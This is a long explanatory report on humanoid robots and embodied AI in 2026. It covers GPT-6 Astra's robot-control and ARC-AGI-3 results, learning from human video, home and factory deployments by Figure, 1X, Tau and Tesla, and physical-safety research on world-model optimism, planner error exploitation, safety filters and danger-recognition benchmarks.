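One way around these weaknesses is to have other software control the movements. In HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and Caltech, Astra directs a real G1 through five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer. Astra chooses which skill to use and where, and a laptop computes how the arm should move. The robot first explores the kitchen and builds a simulated copy, which lets it remember objects that are out of sight. The robot found a person's pills in a drawer and threw away a spoiled carton, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

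### Slow models in a world that keeps moving

Most simulators pause while a model computes. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between eight and 76 seconds of movement per task, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing in the Joint Research Team's tests. When the team gave Astra demonstrations beforehand and allowed it up to ten times as many steps, its success rate reached 81.9%. Much of the gain came because Astra detected failed grasps and tried again.

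A real robot can't try again so freely, because objects break, motors overheat and someone has to stand by the emergency stop. On a real G1, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and one trial of picking up and dropping an object took over an hour. unwire.hk reports that even in NVIDIA's simulation, Astra took about 18.6 seconds per decision when it chose movements directly, while the specialised models took milliseconds.

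To test the effects of this delay, the Joint Research Team built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running. Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the burner stayed on until about 90 seconds after the egg was ready. By then the egg had charred. Astra knew what to do but was too slow, so a faster model with the same knowledge might have turned off the burner in time.

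Other failures in the apartment had more to do with the body. Astra opened a refrigerator with one arm, but the robot stood where the open door blocked its other arm. When it let go of the handle to reach the bacon, the door swung shut. While moving a book across a desk, it pushed the monitor out of place with the robot's elbow. The Joint Research Team concludes from such cases that Astra plans for the gripper and the object but doesn't account for the rest of the robot. The evidence is a handful of episodes, but the training data for a policy learned from demonstrations would at least have included examples of where the robot should stand.

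Balancing requires even faster control. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced fewer than one. Even when the researchers paused the simulator between commands, the models couldn't make the humanoid stand up, so slowness was only part of the problem, at least for models of that generation.

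A fast policy can supply some of what a slow model lacks. The Joint Research Team trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on demonstrations from the RoboDojo benchmark, then combined it with Astra on the same benchmark.

| Who chooses the movements | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| π0.5 proposes movements and Astra reviews four at a time | 25.8% |
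| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| π0.5 proposes and Astra reviews, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% |

Combining Astra with π0.5 worked only when Astra could correct the movements π0.5 proposed. High-level planning without this check did not improve performance. The best-performing arrangement used about 19 million tokens (the units of text and images that a language model processes), roughly seven times as many as reviewing movements without the demonstrations.

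### Discovering rules by acting

Physical experience might matter because it lets a learner try things and see what happens. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, tests this kind of learning without a body. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with a standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With that setup and the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

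Astra did this by building world models. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take in what order. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, one program predicted the patrols and another compared those predictions with what happened. A model without a body can therefore learn rules from the results of its own actions, then use them to plan.

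These games do not test motor skill. An action has the same effect every time, and the game pauses until the next one. The player never has to estimate how far short of its target a worn arm will stop, or grip a cup harder because it is wet. Astra solved almost every game but completed only 4% of RoboDojo's precision tasks.

Some of this learning carries over to robots. Zhang and colleagues reversed the robot's coordinates, so that a command to move forward sent the hand backward. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight scenes it had solved under normal conditions, and in one of the four it noted that it had forward and back reversed. When they instead shifted every movement by a random offset of about 10 cm, it succeeded in three of the eight. With so few trials, some of these successes could be due to persistence rather than learning. Berman and colleagues found something similar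 in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. Newer models were mostly no better than older ones on their first attempt, but they improved more on later attempts.

### What video shows about physics

Video is the obvious substitute for physical experience, but it leaves out forces. Suppose a robot lifts a cup between two fingers. To keep the cup from slipping, friction has to support its weight:

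2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

Here N is the force from each finger, μ measures how well the surface grips, m is the cup's mass and g is the strength of gravity. A cup of 0.3 kg with a μ of 0.5 needs about 3 newtons from each finger. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs over 7 newtons. A rigid cup looks the same in a video whether the fingers press with 8 newtons or 20. A slip would show that the force was too low, and a dent would show that it was too high, so video can set limits on the force without revealing its value. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that images alone can't fully determine the forces and contact a task requires.

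A video model could generate a convincing video of a robot lifting an object without having learned what makes the lift succeed. Testing whether the model has learned physics requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes, because viewers can judge only whether a video looks right. The test also has to change a physical quantity beyond its range in the training data. If a model has seen balls roll only at low speeds, testing it with a fast ball can show whether it has learned a rule or is copying the closest example.

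Having a robot act on a generated video is a rough version of this test. NEO's hand sometimes missed even when 1X's generated video looked right, so a realistic video can still have inaccurate geometry. The misses don't show whether the video model had learned about force. Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft was accurate enough for a person to complete most tasks in it, but objects in Minecraft don't slip or bend as real ones do.

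### When video of people helps a robot

Robots can still learn a lot from video of people if their model has already been trained on enough robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested how much robot training a VLA needs before it can learn from such video. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they repeated household tasks, for three to five hours per task. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions, and the researchers treated the hand movements as robot actions. They then trained π0.5 on an equal mixture of these recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task.

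Each test involved something that appeared only in the human recordings, such as a new home, new objects or the rule of sorting eggs into cartons by colour.

| Test | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour (accuracy) | 57% | 78% |

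Kareer and colleagues repeated the comparison with six starting networks. The first had no robot training. The next four had learned from 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, recorded on the same kinds of robot as in the tests. The sixth had also learned from many other kinds of robot. The human recordings didn't help the first two networks. On the dresser task, they didn't help the 50% network either and may have made it worse. The networks trained on 75% or more of the combinations clearly improved, and the one that had also learned from other kinds of robot improved most.

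Kareer and colleagues think that varied robot training leads the network to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in the same way. When they plotted the network's internal activity, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters at first and overlapped more as the robot training became more varied. This is a correlation, and because the robot data grew in both size and diversity, the experiment doesn't show which of these increased the overlap.

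The researchers left gripper opening out of the human data because it is hard to tell from a hand how far a gripper should open, so the network learned to use its gripper from robot data alone. The human recordings also came with tracked hand positions, which ordinary web video lacks. The results show that recordings of people can teach a robot where to move and in what order, but they don't show that such recordings can teach it how to grip.

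For clearing the table, recordings from the robot that would do the task worked better than human recordings. Recordings from a different robot arm helped in a similar way to the human recordings, but less than those from the robot that would do the task. A well-trained VLA seems to use human recordings much as it uses recordings from another kind of robot.

### Whether robot data improve reasoning away from the robot

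If a body improves understanding in general, training on robot data should also help a model answer questions that involve no robot, such as whether a stack of plates will topple. Pete Florence, who heads the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding Robots that its latest model generalises partly because of physical data, and not only because of the language model it builds on. But Florence was describing how well the model controls robots, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. Kareer and colleagues also measured only robot tasks.

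Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks suggest that a model can reason well about space, rules and causes without special training on robot data. They don't show whether such training would improve its reasoning further.

A controlled comparison would start with three copies of one vision-language model. The first would train on robot recordings that include the commands, the second on the same recordings without the commands, and the third on an equal amount of ordinary images and text. All three would then answer the same spatial, causal and general questions. A higher score for the first copy than the second would show the value of action data, and a higher score for the second than the third would show the value of robot video. The tests should also cover unrelated subjects, because training on narrow data can degrade what a network learned earlier. Kareer and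 colleagues chose their mixture of recordings partly to prevent this. Neither they nor the teams that tested Astra ran such a comparison, so their results are not evidence for or against the idea that robot data improve general reasoning.

### Which abilities seem to need action data

The best evidence that action data matter for physical tasks comes from giving them to Astra. Studying demonstrations raised its success rate from 15.6% to 29.7% on RoboDojo, and from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks with a simulated humanoid. The form of the data also matters. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra a single demonstration from a different layout, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and when they gave the demonstration in words, it fell to 12.9%. Astra may have benefited in the Joint Research Team's tests because it could study the available demonstrations at length and write its own notes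 and programs.

Astra can do without such data when it can see its errors and correct them in time. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the robot reported after every movement how far the hand was from its target. If the arm was worn, Astra could command another movement to cover the remaining distance, or work out that the arm needed larger commands, without having used a worn arm before. Astra can also find an object, follow an instruction or set a block in a bowl without such data, provided it can see and correct its errors in time.

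Correcting mistakes helps much less with a wet cup, because the robot may drop it on the first mistake. When a plug jams, the camera may not show which edge is caught. A humanoid that starts to fall can hit the floor before a slow model has processed the next image. In these cases the robot needs to know beforehand roughly how its body and the object will respond, and text and ordinary video rarely contain that information. It can come from sources other than the robot's own experience. π0.5 learned from recordings of teleoperated robots, and the many-jointed hands began to grasp after a person wrote down how their fingers should close.

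## What humanoid robots do in homes and factories

Laboratory tests mostly measure whether a robot can do a task. Someone who puts a robot to work also needs to know how often it fails, how much help it needs from people and how soon it breaks down.

### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure announced Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work there without new training. The robot's three jobs were putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them away, and making a bed.

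Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes a test that gave a humanoid robot one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. The four corners of a folded towel had to meet within an inch. A partly finished job scored nothing, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

Figure calls the results zero-shot, but this applies only to the homes and objects. The company had trained a separate policy for each job on recordings of that job from other places. It compared two versions of each policy. One started from random values, and the other from a network trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday tasks. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart:

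| Job | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. Attempts in the same home are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 420 independent attempts. Even so, chance can't explain a gap of 48 points.

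Scoring whole jobs makes the gap look larger. If a room has 14 toys and the robot has the same chance p of putting away each one, it tidies the whole room with probability p¹⁴. A 40% success rate then corresponds to a p of about 94%, and a 5% success rate to about 81%. On this estimate, Index tidied eight times as many rooms by cutting the failures per toy by two thirds.

Figure's trials are good evidence that recordings of people can prepare a humanoid for unfamiliar homes. They don't show that such recordings are better than other data, because the comparison policies started from random values. In Hu and colleagues' humanoid experiment, a random start also gave worse results than networks trained on web images or on other robots. Figure's trials also don't test whether predicting future views helps, because Figure changed only the pretraining.

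Infobae reports that none of the three test jobs makes up more than 1.9% of Index, so the network is unlikely to have trained mainly on them. Still, 1.9% of a single day's uploads to Index is more than 800 hours. Helix 2.5 also matched an earlier Helix 02 policy for the same job with half as much task data, even though the Helix 02 data came from the place where Figure tested it.

Figure's robot could correct some of its mistakes by stepping back to try again or walking around the bed to straighten a fold. In a video that 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes, it missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and picked it up. It was slow with towels, taking more than five minutes to fold four.

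### How small error rates add up

Longer jobs give a robot more chances to fail. In Figure's demonstration of Helix 02, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. If every action succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the job, then:

chance of completing the job = p⁶¹

| Success per action | Success for all 61 actions | Average number of actions per failure |
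|---|---|---|
| 99% | 54% | 100 |
| 99.5% | 74% | 200 |
| 99.8% | 89% | 500 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 1,000 |

To finish the job 90% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.83% per action. A household that ran the dishwasher every day would still see about three failures a month. For a 90% chance of a month without a failure, the robot could fail on only about one action in 17,000.

The formula underestimates how often a robot that can recover from errors will finish a job. If a robot succeeds at 99% of its actions and repairs four out of five failures, only 0.2% of its actions fail permanently. It then completes 89% of jobs, the same share as a robot that fails at 0.2% of its actions and never recovers. Figure says that Helix 02 recovered from errors during its run, but gives no success rate for repeated runs.

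A robot has to notice a failure before it can recover from it, and a world model could help it do so. If the robot predicted that it would be holding a cup, it can compare that prediction with the camera image and find that its hand is empty, though noticing this is not enough if the cup has already broken.

### Home robots with people at the controls

1X sells its humanoid robot NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. At its launch, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner schedules a session with an "Expert", a 1X employee who guides the robot remotely.

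DroneXL (2025) reports that when a journalist tried NEO that month, a remote operator controlled every action. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator, two minutes to fold a sweater, and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher.

A person was making NEO's decisions, so poor AI can't explain why the robot was so slow. The cause may have been its hands and motors, or the difficulty of working through a headset without a sense of touch. A better policy won't help if the hardware is the problem. If the headset is the problem, a policy could eventually work faster than the human operators, but one that only imitates their recordings will start out just as slow.

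BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that NEO probably can't do any task longer than about 30 seconds alone. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, published after 1X started production in 2026, also describes a robot that does basic chores by itself and leaves harder ones to Experts. 1X has blocked cooking altogether for now. The company hopes its world model, which generates a video of a task before the robot attempts it, will reduce the need for Experts.

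1X started producing NEO in Hayward, California, at the end of April, with an initial capacity of up to 10,000 robots a year. Buyers reserved the first year's output within five days, though each paid only a refundable $200 deposit. Employees got the first robots, and some American customers should receive theirs before the end of 2026. Until they do, most information about NEO's daily performance comes from 1X.

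Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, sells cleaning visits instead of robots. It began sending humanoids into homes in late July 2026. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported in December that selected applicants could book them for $30 an hour. Usually two robots come, and a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI. That summer the company had only eight humanoids, most of which it used for development, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*.

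The robots are 1.32 metres tall and weigh about 35 kilograms. They vacuum, mop and wipe surfaces, and with a remote operator's help they can also load a dishwasher, change sheets and scrub a bath. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that they won't climb ladders, work outdoors or handle medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay at home throughout the visit. One customer thought the robot sprayed and wiped a surface fairly well but was less effective on the bathtub.

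That customer's account appears in Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which also gives the average price of a human cleaner in San Francisco as $85 an hour. Tau's lower price doesn't show that robots clean more cheaply, because the company probably accepts a loss in return for training data. It still needs an operator for each robot, the robots themselves and a minivan to deliver them. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the technology isn't ready for complete cleaning jobs in real homes, according to HuffPost's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*.

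### Factory work and machines that wear out

A factory can give a robot the same parts in the same place all day, so the robot doesn't need to be as good at handling surprises. Figure's best-known factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Reports disagree on which model did the work, but BMW says it was Figure 02, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The confusion may have arisen because 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since gone to the same plant, according to the investment-research site Sacra.

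During a ten-month pilot at BMW in 2025, Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars. It averaged about one part every 50 seconds and roughly 29 hours of work a week. At this pace, a robot with a 99% success rate would misplace a part about every 83 minutes, and one with a 99.8% success rate would misplace one about every seven hours. BMW's totals leave out failed placements and the times when a worker had to help, so they can't be used to calculate Figure 02's success rate.

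BMW also had to adapt the plant to the robot, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage. Humanoids remain rare in industry, where about five million robots of all kinds were in use in 2025.

Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. It called these its first production-quality robots and said the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the company gave neither a production count nor a price. The line has space for a million robots a year. The first ones will collect training data before they do productive work in Tesla's factories.

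ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) describes the reliability of Tesla's Optimus robot as a major hurdle. Tesla wants Optimus to work for long periods without frequent repairs or broken parts. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects engineers to work on reliability and service life until the end of 2027, when deliveries to other companies should begin. The robot's hands are the hardest part to design.

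Hardware reliability is separate from a policy's success rate, since a robot could choose every movement correctly and still stop because a wire had snapped. Sacra reports that Figure's months at BMW exposed weaknesses in its robots' forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for Figure 03. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. If a robot working at BMW's pace bent a wrist wire ten times for each part, such a wire would last about 28,000 hours, or a little over three years of continuous work.

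### Why demonstrations mislead

Humanoids competed in the high jump and table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026. Such feats are poor evidence that a robot can do useful work, because of what Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Hindustan Times explains that a robot can practise a movement far more often in simulation than in reality, and that this works well where the simulation closely matches the world. The robot then moves like a gymnast performing a memorised routine blindfolded. If a kerb, a wall or a small child gets in the way, it can't adapt and falls.

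Folding a towel is harder to simulate than a somersault, even though it is easier for people, because physics equations handle cloth less well than a jointed body on a flat floor. Engineers can add random obstacles such as kerbs to a simulation, but only the kinds they think of. Some companies are therefore turning to learned world models as training environments, although these are also unreliable in situations far from their training data.

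Most humanoids don't yet have ordinary jobs. The research firm Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, so shipment figures are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do. Falling prices make uses like entertainment and research affordable. The average cost of a Unitree humanoid dropped by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan.

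A video can also hide who is controlling a robot. When Tesla showed Optimus robots serving drinks to guests in October 2024, people were partly controlling them remotely, and SMARTmania notes that Musk didn't mention this on stage. Even genuine footage can leave out failures. Adcock posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes, but if folding four towels takes five minutes, the 87 successful towel runs alone would last over seven hours. The counts of successes and failures are therefore more informative than the footage.

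### Four ways to gather experience

Companies need recordings from many places, and they disagree about how to get them.

| Method | Example | Includes robot commands and their effects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation in real homes | Tau's cleaners, NEO's Experts | Yes | Each hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time |
| Video of people | Figure's Index | No | Doesn't show what commands or forces a robot needs |
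| Data factory | AgiBot in Shanghai | Yes | Purpose-built rooms vary less than real homes |
| Robot fleet | Tesla's planned Optimus Academy | Yes | Someone has to build and maintain thousands of robots |

Teleoperation yields the most directly useful data, but it is expensive. Figure wrote when it introduced the first Helix that teaching a robot one new behaviour took either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. Tau and 1X reduce the cost by charging customers for sessions that also produce data. Tau makes recording a condition of its service and states on its website that the video is the training data, not a byproduct of the cleaning.

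Video of people is much easier to collect in bulk. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people in 108 countries had earned $15 million by filming themselves at work. Its 44,000 weekly users uploaded 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that by September the app had more than 86,000 weekly users and received about 35 minutes of video a second. Every 1,000 hours of video includes 373 different tasks and 116 places.

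Training data must be varied and good enough in quality, as well as plentiful. Figure had tried buying recordings, but the vendors couldn't meet these requirements. The company now rejects poor footage, checks users for fraud, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix of tasks before training.

To test whether more video helps, Figure trained four networks on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. With more data, the finished policies better predicted actions in recordings they had not seen. Figure used the smaller networks to forecast the largest one's error almost exactly before training it. This is good evidence that more human video improves action prediction, but the experiment didn't measure how many more beds or towels the robot would handle correctly.

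Human video seems most useful for teaching a robot where to go. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate from human video alone. Its network only had to output a walking speed and direction, which are visible in video. Helix 2.5 still needed further training for each job involving towels or beds. Asimov, another San Francisco start-up, tries to record more than a camera can by paying people to wear sensors as they work. It also sends cleaners wearing sensors to people's homes.

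AgiBot's data factory, which opened in 2024, covers 3,000 square metres and includes a mock convenience store. Operators there control robots remotely, so the recordings include the operators' commands. The operators can also repeat a difficult task as often as necessary. But a robot that has practised only in a mock store may struggle in a real one because the two differ, just as a policy trained only in simulation can fail on a real robot.

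A fleet of robots could collect data that combines real places with real commands. Tesla already collects driving data from millions of cars, but Musk acknowledges that Optimus has no such fleet. The company therefore plans an "Optimus Academy" of 10,000 to 20,000 robots that practise tasks and supply data for the next version of the model. 10,000 robots would each have to work about five hours a day to match the hours of video that people upload to Index. The robots' data would be more useful for learning control because it would include joint readings and the results of failed actions.

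Robots wear out over months of work, so a fleet's recordings could show how the effect of a command changes as a joint ages. To test self-models under realistic conditions, a company could use this data to update the body model in half of a group of robots with similarly worn joints, then compare how often each half drops a cup.

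## Physical safety: evidence from tests, incidents and standards

A robot that drops a cup fails at its task, and if the cup holds hot tea and a child is standing below, it can also injure the child. Prediction could prevent such accidents, but planning with an imperfect model can also cause them.

### How a planner selects its own errors

A model whose errors are random should make a robot too cautious about as often as it makes it too bold. Planning upsets this balance, because the planner acts on the best-looking prediction out of many. Suppose a robot has to reach past a child, and its planner looks for the path that leaves the largest gap between elbow and head:

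predicted gap = true gap + error

Suppose also that every path really leaves 10 cm and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 cm.

| Paths compared | Predicted gap of the chosen path | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 16 cm | 10 cm |
| 100 | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 1,000 | 23 cm | 10 cm |

The more paths the planner compares, the more it overestimates the safety of the one it picks. The model's errors also tend to be largest for movements and scenes unlike its training data, so the planner will often choose a path the model has learned little about. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the search concentrates on actions that the model's errors happen to make look better than they are.

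A longer search also finds more of the good real paths. To see which effect is larger, Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, stopped a planner after each round of its search and carried out the plan in a simulator. In a task that involved moving through a doorway, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted throughout that the plans were getting better. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, further search produced plans that failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. The doorway task is an extreme case, partly because some position labels in its training data were wrong.

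Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second network, an inverse dynamics model that estimates how far the robot must have moved, given the predicted states. If the estimate doesn't match the planned commands, the plan gets a worse score. Success on the doorway task rose from 39% to 76%, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. Restricting the search to familiar actions is simpler, but *Back on Track* (2026) reports that it reduces but doesn't eliminate this exploitation of errors.

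Replanning can also make up for choosing a bad plan. In one maze task in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), the planner's final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 56.2%. The system still did well when it could look again and revise its plan. A robot can correct a misplaced block this way, but it can't undo an injury from hitting someone on the head.

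### World models that expect success

Some models are also biased towards success before any search begins. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, a model was instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton but generated a video of a perfect lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data that consist mostly of successful attempts.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models predict success for actions that fail. They altered successful recordings, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. A world model trained only on the standard data gave a success score above 0.5 to 80% of 484 verified failures. After further training on altered recordings and their true outcomes, four versions of the model gave such scores to 30% to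 43% of the failures. On a real arm, a model given further training only on successful demonstrations predicted images that looked like success for 27 of 30 failures. Two versions that also trained on altered recordings did so for 10 and 12.

A less optimistic model doesn't always predict better. In the main test, the share of successful actions that the model scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures, so a robot that relied on it would hardly ever act. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how well the model ranks successes above failures. In the main test, this measure improved from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.74 out of a perfect 1.

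Optimism matters before a robot reaches anyone's home, because developers use world models to test policies without risking hardware. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared such estimates with the simulator's results for four policies on three two-armed tasks. For the baseline model, the best-fitting line was:

estimated success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

The world model estimates a 91% success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 90% of the time, but 18% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. It overestimates the worst policies most, often by showing a completed task after a failed grasp. Training on altered actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) also reports overestimates, and the weakness it still finds is in failures that depend on contact, which are the failures most likely to hurt someone.

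*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used a video model to estimate success and look for unsafe behaviour, and checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. A simulated test can include a hand beside a closing laptop without endangering anyone. Developers learn more when the simulated robot behaves dangerously than when it behaves well, because the simulation is biased towards success.

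### Slowing down when a prediction is doubtful

A robot could avoid some accidents by acting only on predictions that are likely to be reliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several predictors and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of ordinary cases. To limit false alarms to about 5%, an engineer would choose a threshold that 95% of those cases stay below. The filter treats unfamiliar states like collisions, and overrides the robot's policy before either becomes unavoidable. In tests on a real Franka arm, the filter steered the robot back to safe, familiar actions.

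A fixed threshold can't respond to a robot that changes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image, and uses recent errors to set a margin, q:

safety score = lowest score of any state within distance q of the predicted state

After a series of bad predictions, q grows, and the filter behaves as if the worst plausible outcome were true. If a worn arm kept stopping short, the robot would start to keep further away from people, even if nobody had noticed the wear.

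This method can react only after an error, and the first error may be the harmful one. Disagreement among predictors can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. When Tian and colleagues tried to detect bad plans from the model's own predictions, the best score was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The planner had selected those plans because they looked normal. The filters are therefore more promising for checking a policy that isn't searching for high scores than for checking a planner that is.

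### Why switching off a humanoid is dangerous

These filters assume that the robot has something safe to do instead. A factory arm usually does: it cuts the power, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot without power falls over. The energy it releases is:

energy = mass × gravity × height of the centre of mass = 30 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 250 joules

These numbers roughly fit 1X's NEO, which weighs 30 kg and is 168 cm tall. Its fall would release about as much energy as a 5 kg bag dropped from five metres. If the robot toppled stiffly, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second. Its legs would more likely buckle, and a soft covering like NEO's would spread the force, so a person underneath would absorb only part of the energy. A 90 kg Atlas with its centre of mass at one metre would release nearly 900 joules.

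Instead of cutting power immediately, a robot can make a controlled stop by crouching or sitting first. A layered controller makes this easier because it can freeze the arms while the balance layer keeps running. But a controlled stop depends on motors, sensors and software, any of which may have caused the emergency. If a robot is striking someone, cutting the power is probably best, even though the robot will fall. If it has only lost a camera while standing next to a cot, it should crouch. Somebody has to decide in advance which faults trigger which response, and a robot in mid-step or holding a hot pan may have no good option.

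### Tests of whether robot models recognise danger

A robot needs to recognise dangers that balance and collision checks don't cover, such as a toddler being given a pill. Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test that kind of judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used scenarios based on hospital injury reports and gave models written rules to follow. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly 87.6% of the time with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and 94.7% with the best of the rules written for the purpose, compared with 49.2% for random guessing.

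The second version showed that recognising a danger in text is the easy part. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025:

- *Text.* The three best models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios, on average.
- *Video.* Accuracy was 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5.
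- *Timing.* Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 75 cm in that time.
- *Limits of the body.* Models read a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and pointed to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

The last test concerns a self-model in the sense of a model of one's own abilities. The AI models were given the robot's limits in writing but couldn't reliably apply them to what they saw. Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 involved practical matters, such as whether an object suited the gripper. Training seems able to fix much of this, because Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 extra examples and it had a lower violation rate than any of the leading models.

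Newer models score far better on related tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribes these figures from a chart that DeepMind published in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a VLA:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
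| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. A score of 93% still leaves one error in 14. Utomo notes that the streaming version of the model accepts only one image a second. Someone walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second can cross the one-metre zone between two images.

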